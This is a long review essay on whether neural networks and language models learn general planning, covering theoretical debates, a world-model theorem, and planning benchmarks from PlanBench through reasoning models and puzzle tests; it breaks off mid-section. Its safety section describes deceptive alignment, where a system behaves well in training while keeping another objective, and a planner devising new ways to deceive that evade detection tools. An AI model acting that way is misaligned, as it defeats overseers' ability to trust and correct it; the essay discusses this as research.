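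GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known language model at the time, seemed to support Ngo's view, since it knew a great deal but showed little ability to pursue goals. Yudkowsky thought it had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns, and he doubted that simply making such models larger would produce general intelligence. But he didn't think a system's abilities would be neatly limited to what it had been trained on. He recalled a network that had learned from passages of a few hundred tokens and then handled passages about ten times as long.

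Yudkowsky also accepted that a system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining many memorised patterns with a deep search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. So he and Ngo agreed that shallow methods could achieve something impressive, but disagreed about whether they could produce research that would make the world safer.

Yudkowsky's claim is also broader than Wentworth's. He described a cat whose brain changes a little whenever it fails to catch a mouse. When the cat later uses the changed patterns, it may not be searching, but he still counted its behaviour as a primitive form of goal pursuit because the patterns work together to catch mice. Finding no search algorithm inside a capable network would therefore count against Wentworth's argument but not necessarily against Yudkowsky's.

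### A world model is not yet a planner

In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model. By "world model" they mean the probability of each possible next state after each action.

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a robot hand succeeds in 80% of its attempts to stack a block. An experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways, by making 50 attempts of which at most 30 succeed or 50 of which more than 30 succeed. The agent's first action commits it to one of these. A competent agent will choose "more than 30" because that is more likely. The experimenter then repeats the test with 31, 32 and so on, and at about 40 the agent switches to the other option. Since 40 is 80% of 50, the experimenter has learned the hand's success rate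 from the agent's choices alone.

The theorem considers every goal with at most *n* steps, and assumes that the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If the true probability of some result is *P*, the estimate *P̂* that an experimenter can extract satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If *P* is 0.8 and δ is zero, the error is at most 0.18 for goals of up to 11 steps and 0.06 for goals of up to 101 steps. An agent that pursues longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also showed that an agent limited to one-step goals need not have an accurate model.

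The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent can see the whole state, and that every state is reachable from every other, so no mistake is irreversible. The agent must also do well on *every* goal up to the given length, even odd ones like stacking a block at most 30 times out of 50. Real systems don't meet that standard. In a small artificial environment, though, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed at some goals but did well on average.

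The result limits one of the efficiencies that Millidge described. A network trained for a single reward can ignore anything that doesn't affect that reward, but it can ignore less as it serves a wider range of goals.

The theorem doesn't show that the network plans. It concerns what an experimenter could deduce from the agent's choices, and it would apply equally to a gigantic table that lists the right action for every goal and situation, even though the table does no search. Even a system that consults an explicit world model learns from it only what each action leads to. Finding a useful sequence of a hundred actions takes further computation, and a blind search for one may never finish.

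A real network could not hold such a table for a complicated world, so it must use something more compact. The theorem does not establish whether that is a planner or a large set of reusable methods.

### Present or absent

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (Thane Ruthenis, 2023) makes the bolder claim that general intelligence is a single algorithm, which a system either has or lacks. The algorithm takes a goal and a description of any situation, even one that involves newly invented concepts, and works out what to do without much trial and error. Ruthenis compares it to Turing completeness, the ability to run any computer program given enough time and memory. A system that falls just short of this threshold has limits that a system above it does not.

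Ruthenis believed the language models of 2023 lacked the algorithm. A model can add 3 to a variable with a nonsense name it has never seen, such as "vulpnftj", if the question gives the variable's value. He explained this by proposing that the model has stored an arithmetic module with blanks for names and numbers. More abstract modules might have blanks for the type of equation or the branch of mathematics. A model could handle an enormous number of new combinations by filling in these blanks, without creating a new module.

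This is a plausible account of how stored knowledge can resemble planning, but it makes the claim hard to test. If a model learns a new game, Ruthenis can say the game was close to ones it already knew. He acknowledges this problem. An AI that invented a new field of science would convince him, but he thinks any AI capable of that would already be too dangerous to test.

A commenter on the essay argued that its comparison with Turing completeness undermined its own argument. Very simple systems are Turing-complete, and programmers have combined computers with planning algorithms for decades without any sudden leap in capability. The commenter argued that general strategies contribute little by themselves, and that most improvement comes from accumulating specific concepts, heuristics and tools. Classical planners support this view, since they are useful only where someone has written a good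 description of the problem.

Ruthenis replied that the algorithm becomes useful only with a rich model of the world. He asked readers to imagine losing all memory of tic-tac-toe, hearing the rules again, and having an hour to think before playing an opponent who moves at random. Most people would soon notice that the centre square is valuable, and would win easily. He took this as evidence of an algorithm that derives new heuristics from rules alone. The commenter saw no need for a special algorithm, since people bring to the game many concepts they learned through language and culture.

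Yudkowsky had argued about this with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Hanson held that ability comes mainly from a large stock of accumulated content, and he praised Cyc for concentrating on that. Yudkowsky answered that people can design cars although no part of the human brain evolved for car design. In 2021 he cited GPT-3 as evidence for his side, because a single, fairly simple design had learned to do many different things. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 favoured Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. But GPT-3 acquired its abilities from an enormous amount of human writing, so its range counts against the idea that every field needs its own specially built system, but much less against Hanson's view that ability is mostly content.

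### Do people have a general planner?

In an essay written in January 2023 and published in 2026, Schmied doubts that people are general planners, even though they are the standard example. The essay discusses an example from Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, in which someone looks forward to eating a prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, and orders one well in advance. Byrnes regarded this as the brain planning with its learned model of the world. Schmied argues that the person has probably just picked up the habit of ordering food ahead from others. Similarly, pupils near the end of school compare universities because others their age do. Behaviour can look well planned even if nobody planned it, because cultures preserve habits that work.

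If this is right, human planning is weak evidence that training will produce a general planner. But Schmied relies mostly on introspection and claims little knowledge of the relevant sciences. Van Opheusden and colleagues found signs that people look several moves ahead in an unusual board game, where cultural habits should offer little help. That makes it harder to believe that all human planning is habit, though it doesn't refute Schmied, whose claim is about plans over weeks and years. Millidge reads the psychological research as showing that people rely on habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and can plan when it is new and they have the energy.

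Byrnes expects dangerous planners to come from a kind of AI other than language models. In essays from 2025 and 2026, he argues that language models owe most of their abilities to imitating human writing. He expects them to be overtaken by a more brain-like design that keeps learning about the world from its own experience and chooses actions by predicting which outcomes its reward function will rate highly. He points out that human brains developed science and technology without an existing library to imitate. Because his prediction concerns a type of system that doesn't exist yet, good planning by language models would not confirm it, and on his view their planning poorly would not show that general planners are far away.

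### What a general planner would mean for safety

A general planner could make a wrong goal much more dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues describe a network trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody could tell which during training. In a later maze with blue doors and red objects, a network that plans could navigate skilfully to the wrong target, while one with a less flexible policy might get lost.

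Their most worrying case, which they call deceptive alignment, is a system that understands its training well enough to behave as its developers want while keeping a different objective. Good behaviour during training would then be weak evidence of what the system will do later. In 2019 they thought that existing systems did not contain dangerous mesa-optimizers and that nobody knew whether future systems would.

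Ruthenis argues that a general planner would also defeat some safety measures. Developers might find and disable a stored method for deceiving people, but a planner could work out a new one if deception served its goal, and tools that look for known methods would miss it. If the planner has little influence on the system's behavior at first, researchers' experiments would mostly reveal its stored methods, so their safety techniques might fail once the planner controls that behavior.

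Restricting a system to writing plans may not make it much safer. Ngo suggested that a system that only describes what would work in a hypothetical case could be safer than one that acts. Yudkowsky answered that such a system still selects plans by some criterion, and that someone could give it a real problem without changing anything inside it.

Wentworth suggested that if researchers could find the planner inside a network and identify where it receives its goal, they might be able to replace that goal with one they chose. This would require much better tools for reading networks than researchers had in 2022, and a reliable way to express the right goal.

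If advanced systems instead rely mainly on learned policies, Millidge expects that their behaviour will stay closer to their training examples and that sudden jumps in ability will be less likely. Developers could then influence a system by choosing its data as well as its rewards. Such a system could still apply a harmful method or extend a good one to the wrong situation. Hubinger and colleagues suggest making learned search less likely by training many narrow systems instead of one general system, but the developers of leading language models have trained general systems.

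### What each side predicts

If Ruthenis is right, ability should rise sharply across many fields once training has assembled a general planner. Hanson's view implies slower growth as systems accumulate content. Progress alone may not show which view is right, because a larger collection of text adds content in many fields at once. The two views also differ on what should be found inside a network. A general planner should use the same mechanism for different goals and domains, while stored methods should be more specific to each domain. Researchers later began to look for evidence of such a shared mechanism.

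In 2021, Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed on a more direct test. If a system has only memorised shallow patterns, it should fail on examples slightly outside its training data. Yudkowsky imagined that GPT-4, which did not yet exist, might learn to multiply 27 by 18 but be unable to give the area of a 27-by-18-metre rectangle, but added that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already made such a failure seem less likely. A reader then reported that a version of GPT-3 could answer both questions after seeing one worked example about the volume of a cube.

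The test depends on how well the tester knows the training data, because a problem that looks new to a person may closely match something in it. Formal planning tasks reduce this difficulty, because a researcher can change a single rule or obfuscate the names, and a program can check whether the resulting plan works. From 2022, researchers gave language models obfuscated Blocksworld tasks.

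## 2022–2024: language models fail when familiar words are removed

In the summer of 2022, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University gave GPT-3 simple Blocksworld tasks, and it solved almost none of them. GPT-4 later solved about a third, but very few when the researchers renamed the blocks and actions. These results bear on the prediction that a system relying on shallow patterns will fail slightly outside its training data, and they became a standard argument that language models can't plan. Results from reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, have since overturned much of that argument. The scores below apply only to the models of their time.

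### How PlanBench sets and checks a task

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) turned the group's tests into a benchmark. For each domain, a person supplies a PDDL description of the actions, a program that generates random starting positions and goals, and a template that turns each fact and action into an English sentence. Software then generates a problem, has a classical planner solve a different one as an example, and writes a prompt containing the rules, the solved example and the new problem.

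The model has to write one action per line so that a program can translate its answer back into PDDL. A validator called VAL then runs the plan, checking each action's preconditions, updating the state, and checking the goal at the end. Any plan that works counts, even a long one. In one published example, red is on blue, yellow is on orange, and the goal is to have orange on red. Four actions are enough to put yellow on the table and then orange on red. GPT-4 used six because it first moved red to the table as well, as the take-everything-apart rule requires.

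PlanBench has 600 Blocksworld tasks and 285 from Logistics, a domain in which trucks carry packages within cities and planes carry them between cities. With all its variations, it has about 26,250 prompts. The Blocksworld tasks use only three to five blocks. Five blocks have only 866 possible states, including those in which the hand holds a block, and no task needs more than 16 actions (eight to take a tower apart and eight to build another). The classical planner LPG found plans for these tasks that averaged about eight actions.

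Finding a plan is one of eight kinds of test. Another gives the model a starting state and a list of actions and asks for the resulting state. GPT-4 answered 32% of these correctly, compared with 34% of the planning tasks. Search depends on predicting what each action will do, so the low score suggests that GPT-4 would struggle to plan that way. In a third test, the model sees a solved example and a new problem that differs only in the order of the goal's facts. GPT-4 failed 23% of these problems, although it could have solved them by copying the example's plan.

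### Changing the names

The researchers replaced familiar words in the prompts to find out how much the models relied on them. Here are two lines of a Blocksworld prompt, slightly shortened, before and after the change.

| | Ordinary words | Misleading words |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | To pick up a block, it must be clear and on the table, and the hand must be empty | To attack an object, these must be true: province object, planet object, harmony |
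| A step in a plan | Unstack the blue block from the orange block | Feast object b from object c |

"Province" means a block is clear, "planet" means it is on the table, and "harmony" means the hand is empty. Another version uses random strings of letters and digits instead.

A classical planner can solve either version because it doesn't use the meanings of names. It checks whether an action's preconditions appear in the current state. If "harmony" replaces "the hand is empty" everywhere, the same actions are possible in the same states, and a planner like FF calculates the same estimates. Drew McDermott used renamed domains in the 1998 planning competition to check that the planners were general.

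In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues gave the tasks to five OpenAI models. The table shows how many of the 600 Blocksworld tasks each model solved after seeing one solved example in English.

| Model | Ordinary words | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| InstructGPT-3 | 41 | 14 | 5 |
| InstructGPT-3.5 | 54 | 4 | 5 |
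| GPT-3.5 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 26 | 12 |

Without a solved example, GPT-4 solved 210 ordinary tasks, one task with misleading words and none with random strings. When the prompt used PDDL instead of English, it solved only 75 ordinary tasks instead of 206, although PDDL describes the same problem more precisely.

For a while, the gap between performance on ordinary tasks and on those with misleading words widened as models improved. By 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus could solve 356 of the ordinary tasks without an example, but none of those with misleading words.

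One result, however, suggests that writing out the state before each action helps GPT-4 when the words are misleading. Valmeekam and colleagues showed it an example that did this and explained why each action was possible. When GPT-4 imitated the example, its score rose from 26 to 54 out of 600 on tasks with misleading words, but only from 206 to 214 on ordinary tasks. The researchers did not regard this as a significant improvement, and 54 is still a poor score.

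### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, concluded that language models do "approximate retrieval". A language model rebuilds an answer token by token from patterns in its training text, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. The model therefore mixes pieces of many texts and can't guarantee an exact copy even of something it has memorised. It can produce plans that nobody has written before, but also plans that don't work.

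He compared the problem of telling recall from reasoning to a famous interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates who heard it had to think, but later ones may have practised on lists of interview questions, and a language model has read more of those lists than any person. He renamed the tasks to make recall less useful.

Kambhampati also distinguished between knowing about planning and producing a plan that someone can carry out. A model asked for a wedding plan will use its knowledge of weddings to suggest booking a venue, hiring a caterer and sending invitations. But for the plan to be executable, the caterer must be free on the same day as the venue, and the couple must be able to afford both. In his view, many papers that credited language models with planning had used problems where the parts of a goal don't interfere with each other, or had let a person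 keep pointing out mistakes until the plan worked.

GPT-4's mistakes in Blocksworld partly fit this distinction. Valmeekam and colleagues rechecked its plans under easier rules that ignored all preconditions and delete lists. Under these rules, a plan passes if it contains the actions that produce the goal's facts, in any order. About 61% of the plans passed, compared with roughly a third under the real rules, so GPT-4 often chose relevant actions but combined them in a way that didn't work. The other 39% were missing actions needed to produce the goal.

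The idea of approximate retrieval is harder to test when a model succeeds. After the researchers trained GPT-3 further on 1,000 solved Blocksworld tasks, it solved 122 of the 600 separate tasks, up from 6. Kambhampati argued that such training only turns planning into recall. But GPT-3 had not seen those 600 tasks, so it must have learned something that applied to new ones, even if only a crude rule. If every method a model learns from examples counts as recall, no score on a familiar kind of task could show that it plans.

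### Were the tests fair?

Renamed tasks are hard for people too. Someone who reads that attacking an object requires province, planet and harmony may well give up. The researchers tested 50 people on ordinary Blocksworld tasks, and 39 found a valid plan, including 35 whose plans were as short as possible. But they didn't give people the renamed tasks, so nobody knows how far human scores would have fallen. A patient person with pencil and paper could replace the strange words with letters and work through the problem, but GPT-4 usually had to start writing its plan straight away.

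A language model has only one forward pass for each token. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system that takes the same time over every token can't be doing principled reasoning, since some questions need far more computation than others. If so, the experiments mainly show what a model can do without room to search, because the models had nowhere to write down an option, reject it and try another before committing to a first action. Kambhampati's group had tried some prompts that asked for written reasoning and found them largely ineffective, but the models it tested had little training in reasoning that way.

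A model might also have a good plan and make a mistake while writing it down. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 200 tokens has more than an 86% chance of containing a mistake. They call this a failure to execute a plan, which is different from never having learned to make one. If this explains the models' failures, a program that catches mistakes and lets the model try again should fix most of them.

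### A model that proposes and a program that checks

Kambhampati's group had already built such a system, and later developed the idea into a general design called LLM-Modulo. It works as follows:

1. The language model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. One or more checking programs test the plan. One might check preconditions and effects, and another the budget.
3. If every required check succeeds, the system returns the plan.
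4. If not, the system adds the errors to the prompt and asks the model for another plan.

The checkers have to be sound, meaning they never accept a plan that breaks the rules they check. The system may fail to find a plan, but it won't return a bad one unless the description of the problem is wrong. It finds a good plan only if the model eventually proposes one. This is a kind of search in which the model's stored knowledge determines which plans the system considers.

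Valmeekam and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 as the proposer and VAL as the checker. In each domain, they picked 50 tasks that GPT-4 had failed at first and allowed up to 15 rounds of feedback.

| Domain | Tasks solved | Average rounds of feedback when solved |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 41 of 50 | 3.7 |
| Logistics | 35 of 50 | 3.3 |
| Blocksworld with misleading words | 5 of 50 | 7.0 |

If the 50 ordinary Blocksworld tasks were typical of GPT-4's failures, the combined system would solve about 88% of the full set. Many of those failures were therefore fixable mistakes. Fixable mistakes can't explain GPT-4's trouble with misleading words, because it usually failed those tasks even after receiving up to 15 exact error reports.

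In another experiment, the planner LPG started from GPT-4's faulty plans and repaired them. On ordinary Blocksworld tasks, this took 8.9 search steps on average, compared with 15.8 when LPG started from nothing. When the tasks used misleading words, starting from GPT-4's plans gave no advantage, and LPG took 16.1 steps on average.

The checker has to be reliable. When the group let GPT-4 check its own answers to a graph-colouring problem, the results got worse because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. In a more realistic test on travel planning, the best existing method with GPT-3.5 Turbo had solved 0.7% of the problems. Kambhampati and colleagues report that LLM-Modulo raised this very low success rate about sixfold within ten rounds.

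Kambhampati and his colleagues accept that a classical planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on any problem it can handle. Their case for LLM-Modulo rests on the many problems that nobody has described in PDDL. A language model can suggest plans for these problems and draft the descriptions that the checkers use, which a person then corrects. Kambhampati compares this to the work of the people who once interviewed experts and wrote rules for expert systems.

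### Why predicting the next word might not teach planning

These experiments tested models that had already been trained, so they didn't explain why training hadn't taught the models to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan thought next-token prediction itself might be the problem, and designed a very simple task to show how.

In their "path-star" task, several separate paths lead away from one starting point, and the model has to find the path that ends at a given goal. Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 8, and there are two paths:

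- 7 → 3 → 9 → 4
- 7 → 5 → 1 → 8

The prompt lists the six connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal. The correct answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. The easy way to find it is to work backwards. Only 1 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 1, and only 7 leads to 5.

During training, however, the model sees the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. To predict the token after 5, it can look up the only connection that starts at 5, which leads to 1. It can find the next token, 8, in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. This method fails only at the first step, because 7 leads to both 3 and 5.

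Once the model has learned the trick, it can learn to work backwards only from that first step. To get the step right, it has to combine several lookups, and one wrong lookup makes the answer no better than a guess. With ten possible operations at each of five steps, the model might have to find the one correct combination among 100,000, with no reward for getting close. This illustrates the worry that part of a search algorithm may be useless without the rest.

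Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks, including OpenAI's older model GPT-2 and one that isn't a transformer, on up to 200,000 examples. The networks learned the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape their accuracy was about what choosing a path at random would give, which is 50% with two paths and 20% with five. When the researchers chose a random first step for them, the networks almost always followed that path to its end, even when it led away from the goal.

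The networks could learn the task when the answers were in reverse order, as 8, 1, 5, 7, because every step was then a simple lookup. The researchers also tried hiding the answer during training, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt alone. In most cases the networks couldn't learn even the training examples, but they succeeded on some easier graphs. There they learned the later steps first, which suggests they were working backwards. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that this training method didn't work consistently.

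The task shows that next-token training can fail to teach even a simple kind of planning, but not how often this happens with ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they accept that a model might learn the task if its earlier training had included path-finding with the steps written out. A model that can write notes before answering could also list the path backwards first.

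### Joining two known routes

The path-star task puts the whole graph in the prompt. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) had models learn the graph from examples instead. They trained transformers on routes through a single fixed graph, with each example giving a start, a target and a route between them. In the test, the model gets a new pair of start and target and has to write a route without seeing a list of connections.

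At each step, a good next point must satisfy two conditions. It must have a connection from the current point, and it must be possible to reach the target from it. Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with only one layer can store all of this information and find valid routes almost every time. They then studied what training actually teaches a simplified one-layer model. If the current point is *i* and the target is *t*, that model's probability of choosing *k* next is proportional to

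$$\exp\left(W^M_{i,k} + W^V_{t,k}\right)$$

The first number represents whether *i* connects to *k*, and the second represents whether *k* leads to *t*. Training sets both. If *k* never appears after the starting point of a training route to *t*, training keeps lowering the second number, even if *k* does lead to *t*.

Suppose the training routes are A → B → C, A → F → G and C → D → E, and the model then has to get from A to E. It has to go through B, since F leads only to G. But no training route to E passes through B or F, so training has lowered the score of both. Training therefore gives the model no basis for choosing B over F, even though the first and third routes join to form the full answer.

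Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in complete transformers. The models were highly accurate overall, but far less so on pairs of points connected only by combining routes from training. Tests on Blocksworld, where each state is a point on the map, gave consistent results. Such a model can produce routes it has never seen and still lack the ability, basic to planning, to work out that if A leads to C and C leads to E, then A leads to E.

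### Search within a forward pass

Other transformers have learned to make that kind of connection. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find connections in graphs, using a practically unlimited supply of examples. With the right mix of examples, the networks learned to search. The researchers found that the network tracks, for every point in the graph, the set of points reachable from it, and that each layer combines these sets into larger ones. If A's set contains C and C's set contains E, the next layer can add E to A's set.

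This happens for all points at once, so the number of points the network can search grows exponentially with its number of layers. If each layer doubled the distance covered, ten layers could cover a route of 1,024 steps. A single forward pass can therefore contain more search than one might expect from the argument about constant time per token.

But the networks had more trouble learning the task as the graphs got larger, and neither adding parameters nor letting them write out the search step by step solved this. Saparov and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models alone would not lead to reliable search.

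In a later result, the training examples explain more of the failure. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer that has to decide whether two points in a graph are connected. It proves that a model with *L* layers can do this if no two connected points are more than 3<sup>*L*</sup> steps apart, which is 9 steps for two layers and 27 for three.

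Training leads the network to the exact method if most of its training graphs are within that limit. Graphs beyond the limit push it towards a crude rule based on how many connections each point has. When the researchers kept the training graphs within the limit, both the simplified network and ordinary transformers learned the exact method. This complicates the argument that more demanding training favours search, because the network learned a shortcut from examples that were too hard.

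Finding a route on a map that the prompt lists in full is also much easier than most planning. A Blocksworld prompt describes the actions but doesn't list the states, and even ten blocks have far too many states for a network to track what is reachable from each one in a single forward pass. The network would have to generate promising states as it went, and write them down if the search was long. The small transformers did this poorly on larger graphs, but they were trained only on graphs, while a large language model's training data also includes descriptions of search methods and examples of people using them.

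## 2024–2026: reasoning models catch up with classical planners

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model that could write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it gave a plan. By early 2026, the best reasoning models solved about as many planning tasks as the best classical planners, even when researchers replaced every name in the tasks with a random string. Researchers know much less about how the models solve them.

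### Why writing steps down helps

A forward pass does many calculations in parallel but only a few steps in sequence, because each layer needs the previous layer's output and the number of layers is fixed. Suppose someone rearranges five cups a thousand times, following a written list, and asks where each cup ends up. Each rearrangement acts on the result of the previous one. Most complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that no transformer can answer such questions for lists of every length in a single forward pass. A model that writes down the order of the cups after each rearrangement only has to carry out one rearrangement at a time.

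William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this precise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). They considered transformers whose number of intermediate steps can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Under some assumptions about the network's design, these transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with the same kind of limit on its steps. So the objection that a language model spends the same time on every token is weak when the model can write more tokens for harder questions.

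The proof shows that suitable network weights exist, but not that training will find them. It also doesn't make every planning task manageable, because planning is PSPACE-complete and in the worst case probably requires more steps than this limit allows.

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users and disclosed little about its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the training method for its model R1 in January 2025. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The reward depends mainly on the final answer, so the model can write any intermediate text that helps it reach a correct one.

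### o1 on the old tests

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview on PlanBench within about a week of the model's release. It solved 587 of the 600 ordinary Blocksworld tasks, compared with 376 for the best earlier model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. When misleading words replaced the usual names, o1-preview solved 317, far more than any earlier model. When random strings replaced them, it solved 224, but these prompts also used PDDL instead of English, so the names alone may not explain the further drop.

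Kambhampati's group, which had described earlier models as approximate retrievers, wrote that o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner". But o1-preview did far worse on longer tasks. It solved 26 of 110 ordinary Blocksworld tasks with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28 actions. The researchers noticed that its reasoning stopped getting longer as tasks got harder, and suspected that OpenAI had limited the preview version. If so, the full model might have done better.

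They also made 100 tasks impossible by adding a fact to the goal that conflicted with the rest. The model recognised that 27 of these were impossible, wrote a full plan for 54, and returned an empty plan for the other 19. With random strings it recognised only 16, and it wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable tasks impossible.

Fast Downward solved all 600 tasks in every version, in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. o1-preview took 40 seconds on average for an ordinary task and 111 seconds for one with random strings. Running it on 100 tasks cost $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up, argues that a cheaper model paired with a checking program can sometimes match o1 for much less money. Adding a checker to o1 also improved its results.

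### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that reasoning models can't reason. They tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

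The best-known results come from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player first moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, and then the *n* − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

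Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle almost every time, but the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, because carrying out a method should be much easier than discovering one.

In the other disputed puzzle, River Crossing, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with only three pairs, which take 11 crossings to move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few examples. This would fit a system that depends on stored knowledge.

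### Output limits and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply largely written by Anthropic's Claude Opus, identifies a serious mistake by the Apple researchers. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the researchers counted every failure to solve these versions against the models.

Lawsen also blamed the limit on output length. At ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, and the Apple study allowed 64,000. But the solution for eight disks takes about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before reaching the limit. He thinks these models ended their answers early without being cut off. One model's output included a statement that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

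Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, although he ran too few trials for a firm result. The models clearly knew the method, but it appears in many programming textbooks, so writing it down is no evidence that they could have worked it out themselves.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and all Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks. They pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 with eight disks, so the models were making mistakes and not just stopping. They also removed the randomness from R1's token selection, and the model still failed at eight disks.

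A small error rate per move could produce much of this collapse. With its usual settings, R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. If its chance of error was the same at every move, that result implies 99.3% accuracy per move, which predicts the following results for other numbers of disks.

| Disks | Moves required | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
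| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

In 25 attempts at nine disks, such a model would probably succeed once or not at all, and R1 scored zero. So a sudden drop in scores doesn't require a sudden change in the model. R1 also failed when its tokens weren't drawn at random, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, since a model can make mistakes without randomness. A steady rate of mistakes doesn't explain, however, why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, or why the models wrote less.

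The Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of planning, because it requires no search. A player can solve it by moving the smallest disk one peg in the same direction on every other turn, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk on the turns in between. A model that fails has trouble following a long procedure accurately. This would explain why Apple's instructions didn't help.

### What later puzzle tests found

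In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out the output limit, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and restarted the model from the position it had reached. It still failed at about eight disks. This counts against Lawsen's main explanation, although restarting may have made the task harder, since the model had to work out each time where it was in the procedure. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

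Results on River Crossing were very different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It also had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat that held two, including the puzzle Claude had failed to solve. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that held three.

The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty here. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one can return, repeatedly. This rule is always safe because it never separates anyone from their agent, and it moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings. With five pairs and a boat for three, no such simple rule works and only a few sequences succeed. The model did best where it could repeat a pattern and worst where it had to search, as one would expect of a system that relies mainly on simple methods. However, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues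 tested only one model and ran each case only ten times.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) treats the Tower of Hanoi as an engineering problem. A model that must get every step right will almost surely fail eventually, so the paper's system splits the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, into single moves and chooses each one by a vote over repeated calls to a language model. The voting corrects occasional mistakes before they add up.

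*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the puzzle tests to nine families, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers again report abrupt drops in accuracy as puzzles grow. They argue that real reasoning should decline gradually, and conclude that the models rely on brittle heuristics. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, which multiplies the chance of success over all the moves, predicts a sharp drop even when the error rate per move is small and constant. They also list sizes for closed models whose developers haven't published that information, so their figures should be read with some caution.

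### 360 new planning tasks

Corrêa and colleagues compared language models with classical planners on much harder tasks than PlanBench's. They took eight domains from a 2023 planning competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, some with hundreds of objects. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it couldn't run a search program. The validator VAL checked every plan.

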